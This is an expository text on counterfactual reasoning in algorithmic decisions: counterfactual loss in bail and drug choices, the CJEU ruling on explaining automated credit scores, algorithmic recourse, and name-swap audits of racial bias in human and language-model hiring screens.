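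*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, found that the score changed some decisions. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of defendants committed new crimes with the score and 27% without it, and there was no significant difference in days spent in jail or in racial fairness. The researchers' best guess was that the score was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented little crime in Dane County, though it could still have spared people needless bail.

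### Counting a wrong done to someone who would not have offended

An auditor may want to count needless bail as a harm. She can do this for a group, although the claim that a particular defendant would have stayed out of trouble is a counterfactual. If a judge demands bail from 100 people who would each have a 30% chance of offending if released, about 70 of the demands are needless. The auditor gets this number from a forecast of what such people do when released, which is a hypothetical, but she can't identify which 70 demands are needless.

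She can rewrite the harm as something observable. The judge either releases or demands bail from each defendant who would not offend if released, and no bail policy changes the total number of such defendants. Penalizing a policy for each needless bail demand, meaning one made of a defendant in this group, therefore ranks policies in the same order as giving equal credit for each released defendant who stays out of trouble. Whether needless bail deserves a special penalty is a moral question. Someone who thinks it equally wrong to jail any unconvicted person, whatever that person would have done, can instead penalize every detention by the same amount.

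Deaths caused by a drug are harder to count than needless bail decisions, because they depend on two potential outcomes rather than one. Whether bail was needless depends only on what would happen if the defendant were released. A drug has caused a patient's death only if she dies with it and would have lived without it.

### Koch and Imai's theorem

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, proved that this difference decides which losses the data can settle. They define a counterfactual loss ℓ(d; y₀, y₁), which depends on the decision d and on the outcomes under both decisions. An ordinary loss depends only on d and the outcome that actually follows it. A counterfactual loss is additive if one can write it as

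ℓ(d; y₀, y₁) = ω₀(d, y₀) + ω₁(d, y₁) + ϖ(y₀, y₁).

Each ω depends on only one potential outcome. The last term, ϖ, may depend on both, but it does not change with the decision. All the terms may also depend on the person's recorded features.

The theorem assumes strong ignorability. Among people with the same recorded features, the decisions in the data must be unrelated to the potential outcomes, as if made by lot, and each possible decision must have had some chance of being made. A randomised trial of the decision itself meets both conditions. The Dane County trial does not guarantee them, because it randomised whether judges saw the score and left the bail decision to the judges.

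Under strong ignorability, the difference in expected loss between any two policies is identifiable if and only if the loss is additive. The expected loss of a single policy is identifiable if and only if one can write the loss without ϖ. A decision-maker needs only the difference, because ϖ adds the same amount to every policy's expected loss.

Additivity is enough because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and each of these requires the distribution of only one potential outcome, which the data provide. The drug that raises recovery from 21% to 49% shows why additivity is also necessary. If h were one percentage point higher, the drug would harm one more patient in every hundred and help one more, while one fewer would recover either way and one fewer would die either way. No trial of the drug could detect this change, yet it would alter the difference in expected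 loss between treating and not treating unless the loss were additive.

Suppose each death counts as a loss of 1, and a death caused by the drug adds a further k. Setting k to 2 gives the earlier rule that counts harm three times as much as benefit. The expected loss is 0.51 + kh with treatment and 0.79 without it, so the doctor should treat if kh is below 0.28. Because h is at most 0.21, treatment is better for every possible h if k is below 4/3. We can therefore sometimes identify the better choice under a non-additive loss even though its expected value is unknown. With a larger k, the better choice depends on h.

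Now suppose the doctor is equally strict about failing to act, and adds k for each death the drug would have prevented. The expected loss without treatment becomes 0.79 + k(0.28 + h). The next table shows both versions with k = 2.

| h | Loss if treated | Loss if untreated, penalty only for acting | Loss if untreated, equal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.51 | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| **0.14** | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.63 |
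| **0.21** | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.77 |

With equal penalties, treatment is better by 0.84 in every row. The unknown h cancels because the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm always equals the average effect, 0.28. For any k, the advantage of treating is 0.28(1 + k), so the doctor treats, as she would without penalties.

Koch and Imai show that this holds whenever there are two possible decisions. Every additive counterfactual loss then ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss. This result nearly vindicates Dawid, and Koch and Imai themselves note that additive losses are consistent with his 2000 paper. A doctor or judge with two options can therefore replace a counterfactual loss with an ordinary one if it is additive. If it isn't, the best decision under that loss may depend on a number that no trial can provide.

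Assuming monotonicity avoids this problem. If the outcome is a yes or no and the decision can only push it in one direction, h is zero and every counterfactual loss becomes additive, which is why the assumption was so useful in the Dane County analysis. The assumption is not obviously true of bail, since a defendant who strains to raise the money, or loses a job while in jail, may commit a crime he otherwise would not have.

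### More than two possible decisions

With three or more decisions, an additive loss can represent preferences that no ordinary loss can. In an invented example, judges in two counties can release a defendant, supervise him, or detain him until trial. The loss is 10 for a crime, 1 for supervision and 3 for detention, plus 4 for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. The defendants' files look alike, but 50% would offend if released in county A and 90% in county B. In both counties, 30% would offend under supervision and none would in detention.

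| | Release | Supervise | Detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss in county A** | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| **Expected loss in county B** | 9 | 4 | 3.4 |

The best choice is supervision in county A and detention in county B. An ordinary loss could not produce this reversal, because it would compare supervision with detention using only the crime rates under each, and those rates are the same in both counties. Every number here is still a forecast of what happens under one available decision, so Dawid's complaint about untestable correlations doesn't apply. However, his simple rule that only the outcome that occurs should affect the loss no longer holds.

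Removing an option can change how such losses rank the options that remain. Suppose county A abolishes release. If the judge drops the penalty of 4 because nobody can be released, detention's loss falls to 3 and she switches from supervision to detention, although she would never have chosen release. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show that recalculating the loss for each set of options can lead to circular preferences, as in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example. The judge avoids this if she keeps the penalty, but then she penalizes detention for being worse than release, which she can no longer order.

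In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a separate trial of the same risk score in Utah, where judges have more than two options: release, low bail, high bail and detention without bail. They argue that even an accurate risk score is a poor guide to this choice, because it predicts only what a defendant will do if released. A defendant who is very likely to offend if released may be just as likely to offend on bail. They propose additive losses that use the forecasts for all four decisions. Their data also suit the theorem better than the Dane County data, because Utah's judges decide from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files.

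### Harm compared with a default

To use any of these losses, someone must define harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the counterfactual definition at issue in the medical dispute, a definition widely accepted in philosophy. Because it is often unclear what not acting would mean, the paper compares the action with a chosen default action or policy.

The choice of default matters, just as it mattered whether the doctor was starting or stopping the drug. If the default is to give no drug, a doctor who treats no one harms nobody by this definition, however many die. American courts broadly agree that they should avoid jailing people before trial unless the risks of release are high, which is some reason to make release the default for bail. Detention can then harm a defendant, but releasing a man who goes on to rob a shop counts as harming nobody, because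 he would have robbed it under the default too.

The definition captures harm that averages can hide. If a drug kills a patient, the relatives will not accept the drug's average effect as an answer to their complaint. But a loss with a special penalty for this kind of harm is usually the one-sided loss in the table above, so it depends on the unknown h. On the decision-theoretic view, an auditor should instead look for interventionist harm, which is measured against the default. She can then recommend the default for any group that does worse on average under the action, and look for further features that might reveal such groups.

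### Two guns and two antidotes

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue against one-sided losses in *Russian roulette*, using an example in which the better choice is obvious. A person has to spin the cylinder of a gun and fire it at herself. The usual gun has one bullet in six chambers, so she dies with probability 1/6. She may switch to a gun with one bullet in seven chambers, which reduces the probability to 1/7.

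If the two spins are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that she would survive only with the new gun and a 5/42 chance that she would survive only with the old one. If a death caused by switching counts as a loss of 1 and a life saved by switching counts as a gain of one half, the expected value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42, or −1/21, so she should keep the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this "makes no sense".

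They see two ways out: return to a utility that depends only on the outcome, or make the potential outcomes themselves random. They find the first too easy because it gives up the principle of doing no harm, so they prefer the second. Under it, no one is certain to be killed by the seven-chamber gun. Each person has a 6/7 chance of surviving with that gun and a 5/6 chance with the other, so switching improves everyone's chances and harms no one. If we compare these probabilities before applying the penalty, switching has a value of 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6), or 1/84.

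They keep the one-sided penalty for cases like snakebite. Suppose the old antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain gene, and a new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated gene. The figures are the same as for the guns, but switching to the new antidote would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, and the penalty again favours the old one.

A decision theorist would answer that a patient who doesn't know her genes faces the same choice as the person with the guns. Her chance of dying is 1/6 with one antidote and 1/7 with the other, so she should take the second. Snakebite differs in that a genetic test could help. With test results, doctors could give each patient an antidote that works for her, and only the 1/42 with both genes would die. This is a reason to develop the test, but not to prefer the antidote with the higher death rate until the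 test exists. Another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples shows how fragile their distinction is. A company will lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6 if it does nothing, or by 7 if it intervenes. The numbers determine who leaves, yet Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the losses as random.

Dawid has always allowed for chance in individual outcomes, and others have tried to build a theory of counterfactuals that does too. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise between Pearl and Dawid that keeps much of Pearl's theory but drops the assumption that causes determine everything. It also treats the outcomes of the two guns as independent. This is natural for two separate spins but much less so for one defendant under two bail decisions, because the same temper and friends would influence him under both.

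Koch and colleagues defend one-sided losses by applying the numbers from the gun example to a bail hearing. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would if the judge demanded bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 6/42 of defendants and causes it for 5/42. A judge who thinks it is twice as bad for the state to cause harm as to fail to prevent it will release them, and here that conclusion doesn't look absurd. But it may look reasonable because bail is a burden on everyone who has to pay it, rather than because the loss is one-sided. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary loss with a large enough penalty for demanding bail leads to the same choice.

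They also prove that counterfactual losses are coherent, in that they satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the results being ranked include what would have happened under the other options. Surviving when the other gun would have killed you then counts as a different result from surviving when you would have survived with either gun. They also object that Gelman and Mikhaeil's repair is ambiguous, because there are several ways to extend a penalty defined for life and death to probabilities, and some bring back the preference for the six-chamber gun. Both points are fair, but someone with coherent preferences can still prefer a higher chance of dying.

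Coherence does not settle the judge's decision either. If bail causes rearrest for a proportion h of defendants, it prevents rearrest for 1/42 + h, and her one-sided loss favours bail only when h is below 1/42. Under independence h is 5/42, which favours release, while under monotonicity it is 0, which favours bail. Koch and colleagues say that it is not the role of statisticians to prescribe people's losses. A statistician can still tell this judge that her loss and the two rearrest rates alone do not determine whether to demand bail.

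## A refused credit application: explaining the score and advising the applicant

Unlike the bail score, which is only advice to a judge, a credit score often decides the outcome. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people for other businesses. CK wanted to know how the company had reached its result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out what a person in her position can demand under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

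### What the court required

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Dun & Bradstreet said that trade secrecy protected its method. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the company told CK nothing more, and the Vienna city council, which had to enforce the ruling, thought she already had enough information. She had a score and a statement that the company had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. The score showed very good credit standing, but the Viennese court that took up her complaint saw clear signs that she had actually been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month.

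That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data count the same. The expert also wanted CK to get a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

The CJEU requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give this explanation even if the procedure is complex. If the real assessment differed from the score that Dun & Bradstreet sent CK, the company must explain the difference. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them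 to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

The CJEU also wrote that the Viennese judges could find it a sufficient explanation to tell CK how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says this "could in particular be appropriate". Both wordings permit such an explanation but don't require it.

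In May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another complaint, according to *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, on the marketing news site PPC Land. A credit agency had denied making automated decisions, but the court disagreed because other businesses rely substantially on the agency's scores. This test comes from an earlier CJEU judgment about the German agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes it as whether a third party "draws strongly" on the score. The agency in the Austrian case also claimed trade secrets but gave the court nothing to examine. The court gave it four weeks to explain its purposes and its logic. PPC Land mentions no order to show how different data would have changed the score, so the CJEU's suggestion seems to have played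 no part in the outcome.

### The nearest input with a different output

The suggestion closely matches a proposal that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made eight years earlier in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted companies to offer counterfactual explanations even though they believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The CJEU has now found "a genuine right to an explanation" in the same law. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she earned £30,000 and would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. She can understand this without knowing how the model works internally.

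To train a model, a developer keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit. To find a counterfactual explanation, one keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Let x be the applicant's data, f the model and y′ the output she wanted. The computer looks for an input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the desired output y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the real data. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

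Suppose a lender adds an applicant's savings to half her income, both in thousands of euros, and approves the application if the total is at least 30. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 6 gets 26, so the lender refuses her. If only her income may change, the explanation is that she would have been approved with an income of 48. But savings of 10 would also have been enough, as would many combinations of smaller increases in both. Which of these changes is nearest to her actual application depends on the choice of distance measure d.

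| Distance measure | Nearest approved application |
|---|---|
| **Sum of the two changes** | income 40, savings 10 |
| **Straight-line distance** | income 41.6, savings 9.2 |
| **Sum of the changes, with income divided by 10 and savings by 3** | income 48, savings 6 |
| **Sum of the changes, with income divided by 8 and savings by 4** | a tie between income 48, savings 10 and every mixture of the two |

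Wachter and colleagues recommend measures like the last two. They divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a typical person's distance from the median, so that a change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up the changes without squaring them also tends to produce explanations that alter only one or two features.

They showed how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. The network predicted below-average results for a student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. They looked for the nearest input with an average prediction, using the same student and network but three different distance measures. Straight-line distance gave a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6, although American grade averages normally stop at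 about 4. Scaling each feature by how much it varies gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. Their recommended measure left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

The same kind of search, run on an image classifier, finds changes to a picture that are too small to see but make the classifier label it completely differently. The altered pictures seem to lie just outside the range of real images. So an explanation should describe a case that is close to the applicant's and could also exist.

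Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different explanations, since one alone may mention only things they can't change. Another reason is that each explanation reveals only part of what the score depends on, so a lender that prefers not to talk about income can truthfully talk about savings instead. An auditor can make it harder to choose explanations this way by fixing the distance measure before seeing any cases, or by asking for the nearest approved application for each feature separately.

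### What running the score again can settle

As with the stored models discussed earlier, anyone who has a fixed scoring rule can compute both potential outcomes. The applicant's total is 26 with an income of 40 and 30 with an income of 48. Dawid's objection that nobody can observe both outcomes therefore does not apply here.

Dawid's objection stops applying only for statements about the score. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as one in which all other variables stay constant, and they admit that this naively assumes the features are independent of one another. They defend it partly because people can use such explanations to look for errors in their data. The assumption is right for that purpose. If the lender recorded the applicant's income as 40 when it was 48, correcting the entry changes nothing else about her, and rescoring the application shows whether the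 mistake caused the refusal. Dawid thought people could rarely answer questions about the cause of something that has already happened, but this one has an exact answer.

According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. This kind of check serves that purpose well, but it requires the rule that was actually used. In CK's case, re-running the equal-weight calculation would have produced the same very good score that the company had sent her and revealed nothing about the refusal. An auditor should therefore first confirm that the rule reproduces the company's past decisions. The expert's list of other people's scores would have made this possible. The operator's cut-off also matters, because the operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, turned CK down.

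### From explanation to advice

Wachter and colleagues also wanted their explanations to help people get a better result next time. Researchers call this kind of advice algorithmic recourse. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that specialists use "counterfactuals" and "algorithmic recourse" interchangeably. That usage is unfortunate, because an applicant can't edit her features directly. She has to act, for example by taking a better job, and one action may change several features at once.

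People who earn more usually save more. Suppose that, in the invented example, savings equal 0.15 times income plus a personal term for habits and luck. The applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 6, so her personal term is zero. If her income rises to x and the term stays at zero, her savings rise to 0.15x and her total is 0.65x, which reaches 30 when x is about 46.2. The explanation gave a target of 48, so she would have had to raise her income more than necessary to follow it.

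Ignoring such links can also make advice too optimistic. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant whose income exceeds it by 0.5. If her spending stays the same, she needs to earn 0.5 more. If she spends half of any raise, she needs to earn 1 more, and if she spends all of it, no raise will be enough.

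The personal term may not stay at zero either. It may reflect lasting saving habits, but also expenses such as car repairs, which vary from year to year. Suppose the whole term is redrawn at random before her next application, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2. An income of 46.2 then gives her only a 50% chance of approval. For a 90% chance, 0.65x must exceed 30 by 1.28 standard deviations, or about 2.6, which requires an income of about 50.1.

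So the advice could be 46.2, 48 or 50.1, although everybody knows the lender's rule exactly. The uncertainty is about the applicant.

### Advice for one person or for a group

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods for giving such advice. Both assume that the adviser knows which features influence which others, and that no hidden factor influences two of them at once.

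The individual-level method applies Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals. It treats the applicant's personal term as the noise, infers it from her data, and holds it fixed. Because the adviser does not know the exact equations, the method assumes that this noise is normally distributed and added to the rest of the equation, and it averages over many possible curves that fit the data.

The group-level method predicts how people who match the applicant on the features the action cannot affect would do on average if they all took the action. It does not infer the personal term. Ordinary data are enough to identify this average effect, given the assumptions about what influences what.

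For the applicant with savings of 6, both methods give 46.2 as the income at which she has a 50% chance of approval, because her personal term happens to be average. Another applicant has the same income but savings of only 3, so her term is −3. The individual-level method keeps this term and gives 50.8. The group-level method can't use her savings to choose the group, because a raise would affect them, so it treats her as an average saver and again gives 46.2. If she is a careless spender by nature, she will probably still be refused at that income.

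Karimi and colleagues proved that when an action affects other features, the individual-level method cannot in general guarantee its advice without the true equations, whatever the amount and type of data. Plečko and colleagues give an example with two possible worlds. A lender approves anyone with a value of at least 1 on some feature, and an action raises the feature's average by 1. An applicant is at 0.5, half a unit above the average for people who have not taken the action. In one world, she stays half a unit above average when she acts, reaches 1.5, and is approved. In the other, everyone who was above average ends up equally far below the new average, so she stays at 0.5 and is refused. The two worlds produce the same data in every survey and every experiment that observes each person once. This is the aspirin problem again, with a ρ of 1 in the first world and −1 in the second.

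Karimi and colleagues tested their methods on simulated people. One simulation, inspired by a German credit dataset, had seven variables, including income, savings and loan size. They compared three ways of giving advice when a simple linear model made the loan decisions. Here "cost" means the size of the recommended change relative to the range of each feature.

| Method | Share of people for whom the advice worked | Average cost |
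|---|---|---|
| **One fitted set of linear equations, taken as true** | 19% | 15.4% |
| **Individual-level** | 100% | 18.0% |
| **Group-level** | 94% | 23.7% |

In a smaller simulation that broke the assumption about added noise, the individual-level method worked for 95% of people and the group-level method for all of them. The clearest lesson is that advice based on one confident guess at the equations can fail most of the people who follow it. The comparison between the two newer methods is less informative, because the simulated people kept their personal terms after acting, as shown by the fact that advice computed from the true equations worked every time. The individual-level method was built for that situation, which may not apply to real applicants.

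### What stays the same between two applications

Karimi and colleagues think the counterfactual approach is right if the hidden factors mostly describe the person, but that the group-level approach may be better if those factors include circumstances that change between applications. Plečko and colleagues allow for both possibilities by dividing each hidden factor into a part that stays fixed and a part that is redrawn at random.

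They illustrate this with a student who fails an exam, is told to attend the teaching assistants' office hours, and retakes the exam two weeks later. Her ability is the same on both days, but her sleep and stress differ, so she may get a different mark, and may even pass, if she ignores the advice. Advice therefore concerns a second decision about the same person, rather than the first decision replayed with one thing changed.

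In the credit example, let r be the correlation between an applicant's personal term now and at her next application. If the term is now p, next time it has expected value rp and standard deviation 2√(1 − r²). The table shows the income each applicant needs.

| r | Savings 6: 50% chance | Savings 6: 90% chance | Savings 3: 50% chance | Savings 3: 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 46.2 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 50.1 |
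| **0.5** | 46.2 | 49.6 | 48.5 | 51.9 |
| **1** | 46.2 | 46.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

When r is 1, the personal term never changes and each applicant is certain to be approved once she reaches the income shown. When r is 0, an applicant's past savings don't help predict her future savings, so the two applicants should get the same advice.

The number r resembles ρ in the aspirin example, but unlike ρ, it is identifiable. A lender sees both outcomes when someone applies again, so it can estimate r from enough pairs of applications.

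Plečko and colleagues provide methods for doing this, and a test of whether the two applications are related in the mathematical form that their simpler method assumes. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs, the test usually detected when the assumed form was wrong. They based the records on data about real applicants for home equity loans but simulated the second applications, so they have not yet shown how well the methods predict what real people achieve.

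A lender that is just starting to give advice has no pairs to learn from, so it has to guess r or try several values, as in the table. It also has to assume that the changeable part of the hidden factors will come from the same distribution as before, which fails if, for example, people do better on a test because they have taken it before. Later, the pairs will come only from people whom the lender refused and who then acted on the advice. The methods can correct for this only if the decision to act depended on recorded features and not on something hidden, such as an inheritance that an applicant knew was coming.

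### A counterfactual or a forecast

Plečko and colleagues argue that advice requires "some type of counterfactual reasoning". They point out that it is a mistake to set income to its new value, keep the applicant's other features as they are today, and look at how such people do. In the credit example, these are people who have been given an income of 46.2 and have savings of 6. Average savers with that income have 6.9, so these people save less for their income than the applicant does for hers. Their total is 29.1 and the lender refuses them, although the applicant would pass if her personal term stayed at zero. In Plečko and colleagues' own example, this simpler calculation puts the chance of success at zero when it is one half. A correct calculation must use the applicant's present savings to infer what kind of saver she is and then let her savings change, as Pearl's procedure does.

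On the decision-theoretic view, the simpler calculation fails because it treats savings before the raise and savings after it as the same variable. A forecast can use the earlier savings. The adviser can ask how many people who earned 40, had savings of 6 and then got a raise to 46.2 were approved when they applied again. This hypothetical question takes account of what is already known about the applicant, much like the models Dawid uses for treatments given in sequence. The answer doesn't depend on what her savings would have been on the day of her refusal if she had been earning more.

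The decision-theoretic view seems right to treat the advice as a prediction. If an applicant is told that an income of 50.1 will give her a 90% chance of approval, an auditor can check this by following everyone who got similar advice and counting approvals. To find out whether the advice helped, the auditor would also need refused applicants who did not get it, preferably chosen at random, since some people would have been approved the next time anyway.

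Pearl's side is right about how an adviser can make the prediction. With only one application per person, the lender can't do the count, so it needs an assumption about what each applicant carries over to her next attempt. A structural causal model is a convenient way to state that assumption and work out its consequences. Plečko and colleagues add that if hidden factors hardly change, a second application effectively reveals the counterfactual outcome of the first. This is Pearl's argument about the next headache, and it has the same weakness, but an applicant seeking advice needs only the prediction.

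Suppose the applicant with savings of 3 seeks compensation from an employer who underpaid her, claiming that the lender would have approved her if she had received her proper salary. Her next application can't settle this, because her habits and luck may have changed. A court would need to know what her savings would have been when she was refused, which depends on equations that data of this kind can't confirm. A re-run can check only one part of her claim, the scoring rule.

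### When the lender's rule changes

Even a good forecast of the applicant's finances will mislead her if the lender uses a different rule next time. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, cite earlier studies in which advice stopped working because the data had shifted over time, or merely because developers had retrained the model on the same data. They then show that giving applicants advice can also make that advice stop working.

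Refused applicants who learn they need savings of 10 might borrow the missing 4 from relatives for the day they reapply. Their score would reach 30, but they would be no more likely to repay. When the lender updated its model with their repayment records, savings would count for less, and later applicants who followed the same advice might be refused again.

König and colleagues use the example of a company that selects software engineers for interviews. The company's model favours applicants who have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for a degree makes someone a better engineer, but GitHub activity is mostly a sign that someone already is one, and people can fake it with tools that post changes every day. If many refused applicants do so, the company's next model will no longer favour GitHub activity. König and colleagues therefore recommend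 advising people to change only things that cause the quality the company wants.

König and colleagues tested this on several simulated populations and on a model of college admissions fitted to real student data. In the college case, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactual explanations dropped by nearly 80% once the model was updated. The individual-level and group-level methods of Karimi and colleagues did no better, because they are also designed to change the model's prediction rather than the person's qualification. The acceptance rate held in every setting for people who followed advice designed to improve their qualifications. The drop was so large partly because König and colleagues deliberately made the signs of qualification easier to change than its causes.

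Advice to change a cause can fail too. In another of their examples, half the applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified, so the company accepts them all. It refuses applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people tend to be less able to work independently, which the company can't observe directly. If they all get degrees, only about 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the qualified share among everyone with a degree falls to about 43%. The updated model then refuses every applicant with a degree, including those it would have accepted before the advice. Getting a degree was a real improvement for each person first refused, but it made degrees a worse signal for the company.

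A forecast for one applicant therefore depends on how many others receive the same advice. Neither an individual effect nor an average effect for people like her accounts for this. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models the cycle in which people act on advice, their features and true outcomes change, and the lender updates its model. It gives conditions under which a lender can efficiently find a model that remains suitable after people have responded to it. The method assumes that the lender already has a structural causal model of how actions affect features. The result of Karimi and colleagues means that data alone will not generally supply one detailed enough to predict each person's response.

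A lender can reduce this uncertainty for an applicant by promising to judge her next application by the current rule. Her chance of approval then depends only on her income and savings, and the lender bears the loss if people who follow its advice repay less often than it expected.

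## Changing the name on a job application: tests for discrimination

Auditors look for discrimination by changing details that should make no difference to a decision, such as the name on a job application. Economists tested human employers this way long before anyone tested software. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, some with names common among White Americans and others with names common among Black Americans. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that the résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment with some 83,000 applications to 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

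A human recruiter who has just read one application may read a near-copy of it differently, or become suspicious. A stored model has no record of the first application unless someone supplies it, so an auditor can submit both versions and compare the outputs.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues ran this test on fourteen language models released between 2023 and 2026. They took 6,006 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of applications for each. The two applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether it would give the candidate a phone interview. They set the models to always choose the most probable next word, which removed almost all randomness from the answers. The table shows five of the models, with a plus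 sign where the gap favours White-sounding names.

| Model | Yes only to the White-sounding name | Yes only to the Black-sounding name | Gap in callback rates, in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5-turbo** | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
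| **GPT-oss-120b** | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured White-sounding names about as much as human employers had. Seven of the thirteen later models clearly favoured Black-sounding names, and none clearly favoured White-sounding ones. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across model generations, but GPT-3.5-turbo is their only model from before 2024.

A model can score high in one of the last two columns and low in the other. Gemma-4-31B has a clear average gap but rarely changes its answer. GPT-oss-120b has no clear gap, yet it gives different answers in more than a tenth of the pairs. It says yes to only about 13% of applications, so of those it accepts under one name, it would reject more than 40% under the other.

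These figures show that changing the name affects the model's answers, but not necessarily that race does. The study did not include swaps of one White-sounding name for another. If GPT-oss-120b changes its answer just as often when Emily becomes Anne, its answers are unstable under name changes in general. That would be a serious fault in a screening tool, but a different one from racial discrimination. Another hiring audit, *Bias in the Tails* (2026), uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. With that many names, an auditor could compare swaps within a group to swaps between groups.

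Other audits show how much the results depend on the design. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Whether the model rated or ranked applications mattered about as much as the demographic differences, so an auditor should use the same format as the employer. In a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, the size and direction of the bias depended on which cue signalled the group.

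### When the average gap is zero

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 applications to a model that makes no random choices, once under each of two names.

| | Accepted under the second name | Rejected under the second name |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted under the first name** | 420 | 80 |
| **Rejected under the first name** | 80 | 420 |

The model accepts 500 applications under each name, so the average effect of the name is zero. But 160 decisions, or 16%, depend on the name. Perhaps the model accepts some warehouse applications only under the first name and some office applications only under the second.

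If the auditor had instead sent 1,000 applications under the first name and 1,000 different ones under the second, she would have learned only that the model accepts about half of each group. Any share of the decisions, from none to all, could still depend on the name. This is the same uncertainty as the unknown h in the drug trial, and the auditor removes it by sending each application under both names.

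This result is consistent with Dawid's decision-theoretic view, even though a count of individual effects revealed something that the average missed. On his view, a forecast should use everything known about a case, so it need not rely on the average for a whole population. Here the auditor knows the entire application, which together with the name is all the model receives.

When the model is deterministic, the average effect among applications with exactly the same text is also the effect for each one. The 16% is the share of applications for which this effect is not zero. It summarises 1,000 pairs of hypotheticals, and the auditor can check each one by running the model. If the model draws random numbers, the average and individual effects can differ again.

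So the example counts against auditors who report only the average gap, and not against Dawid.

### The name and the person

Re-running the system with a different name can show whether the text of the name changed the output. A rejected applicant may instead want to know whether the employer would have treated her differently if she had been of another race.

The name is only one of the things that can suggest an applicant's race. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that name swaps detect only discrimination based on what people infer from names, and that changing the applicant's zip code would have given a different result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and in which the wording of résumés revealed applicants' identity after researchers had removed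 identifying details. If the rest of an application still suggests that the applicant is Black, changing the name may have little effect, and the auditor could miss real discrimination. Names can also suggest social class, so a difference in results between two names may not be due only to race.

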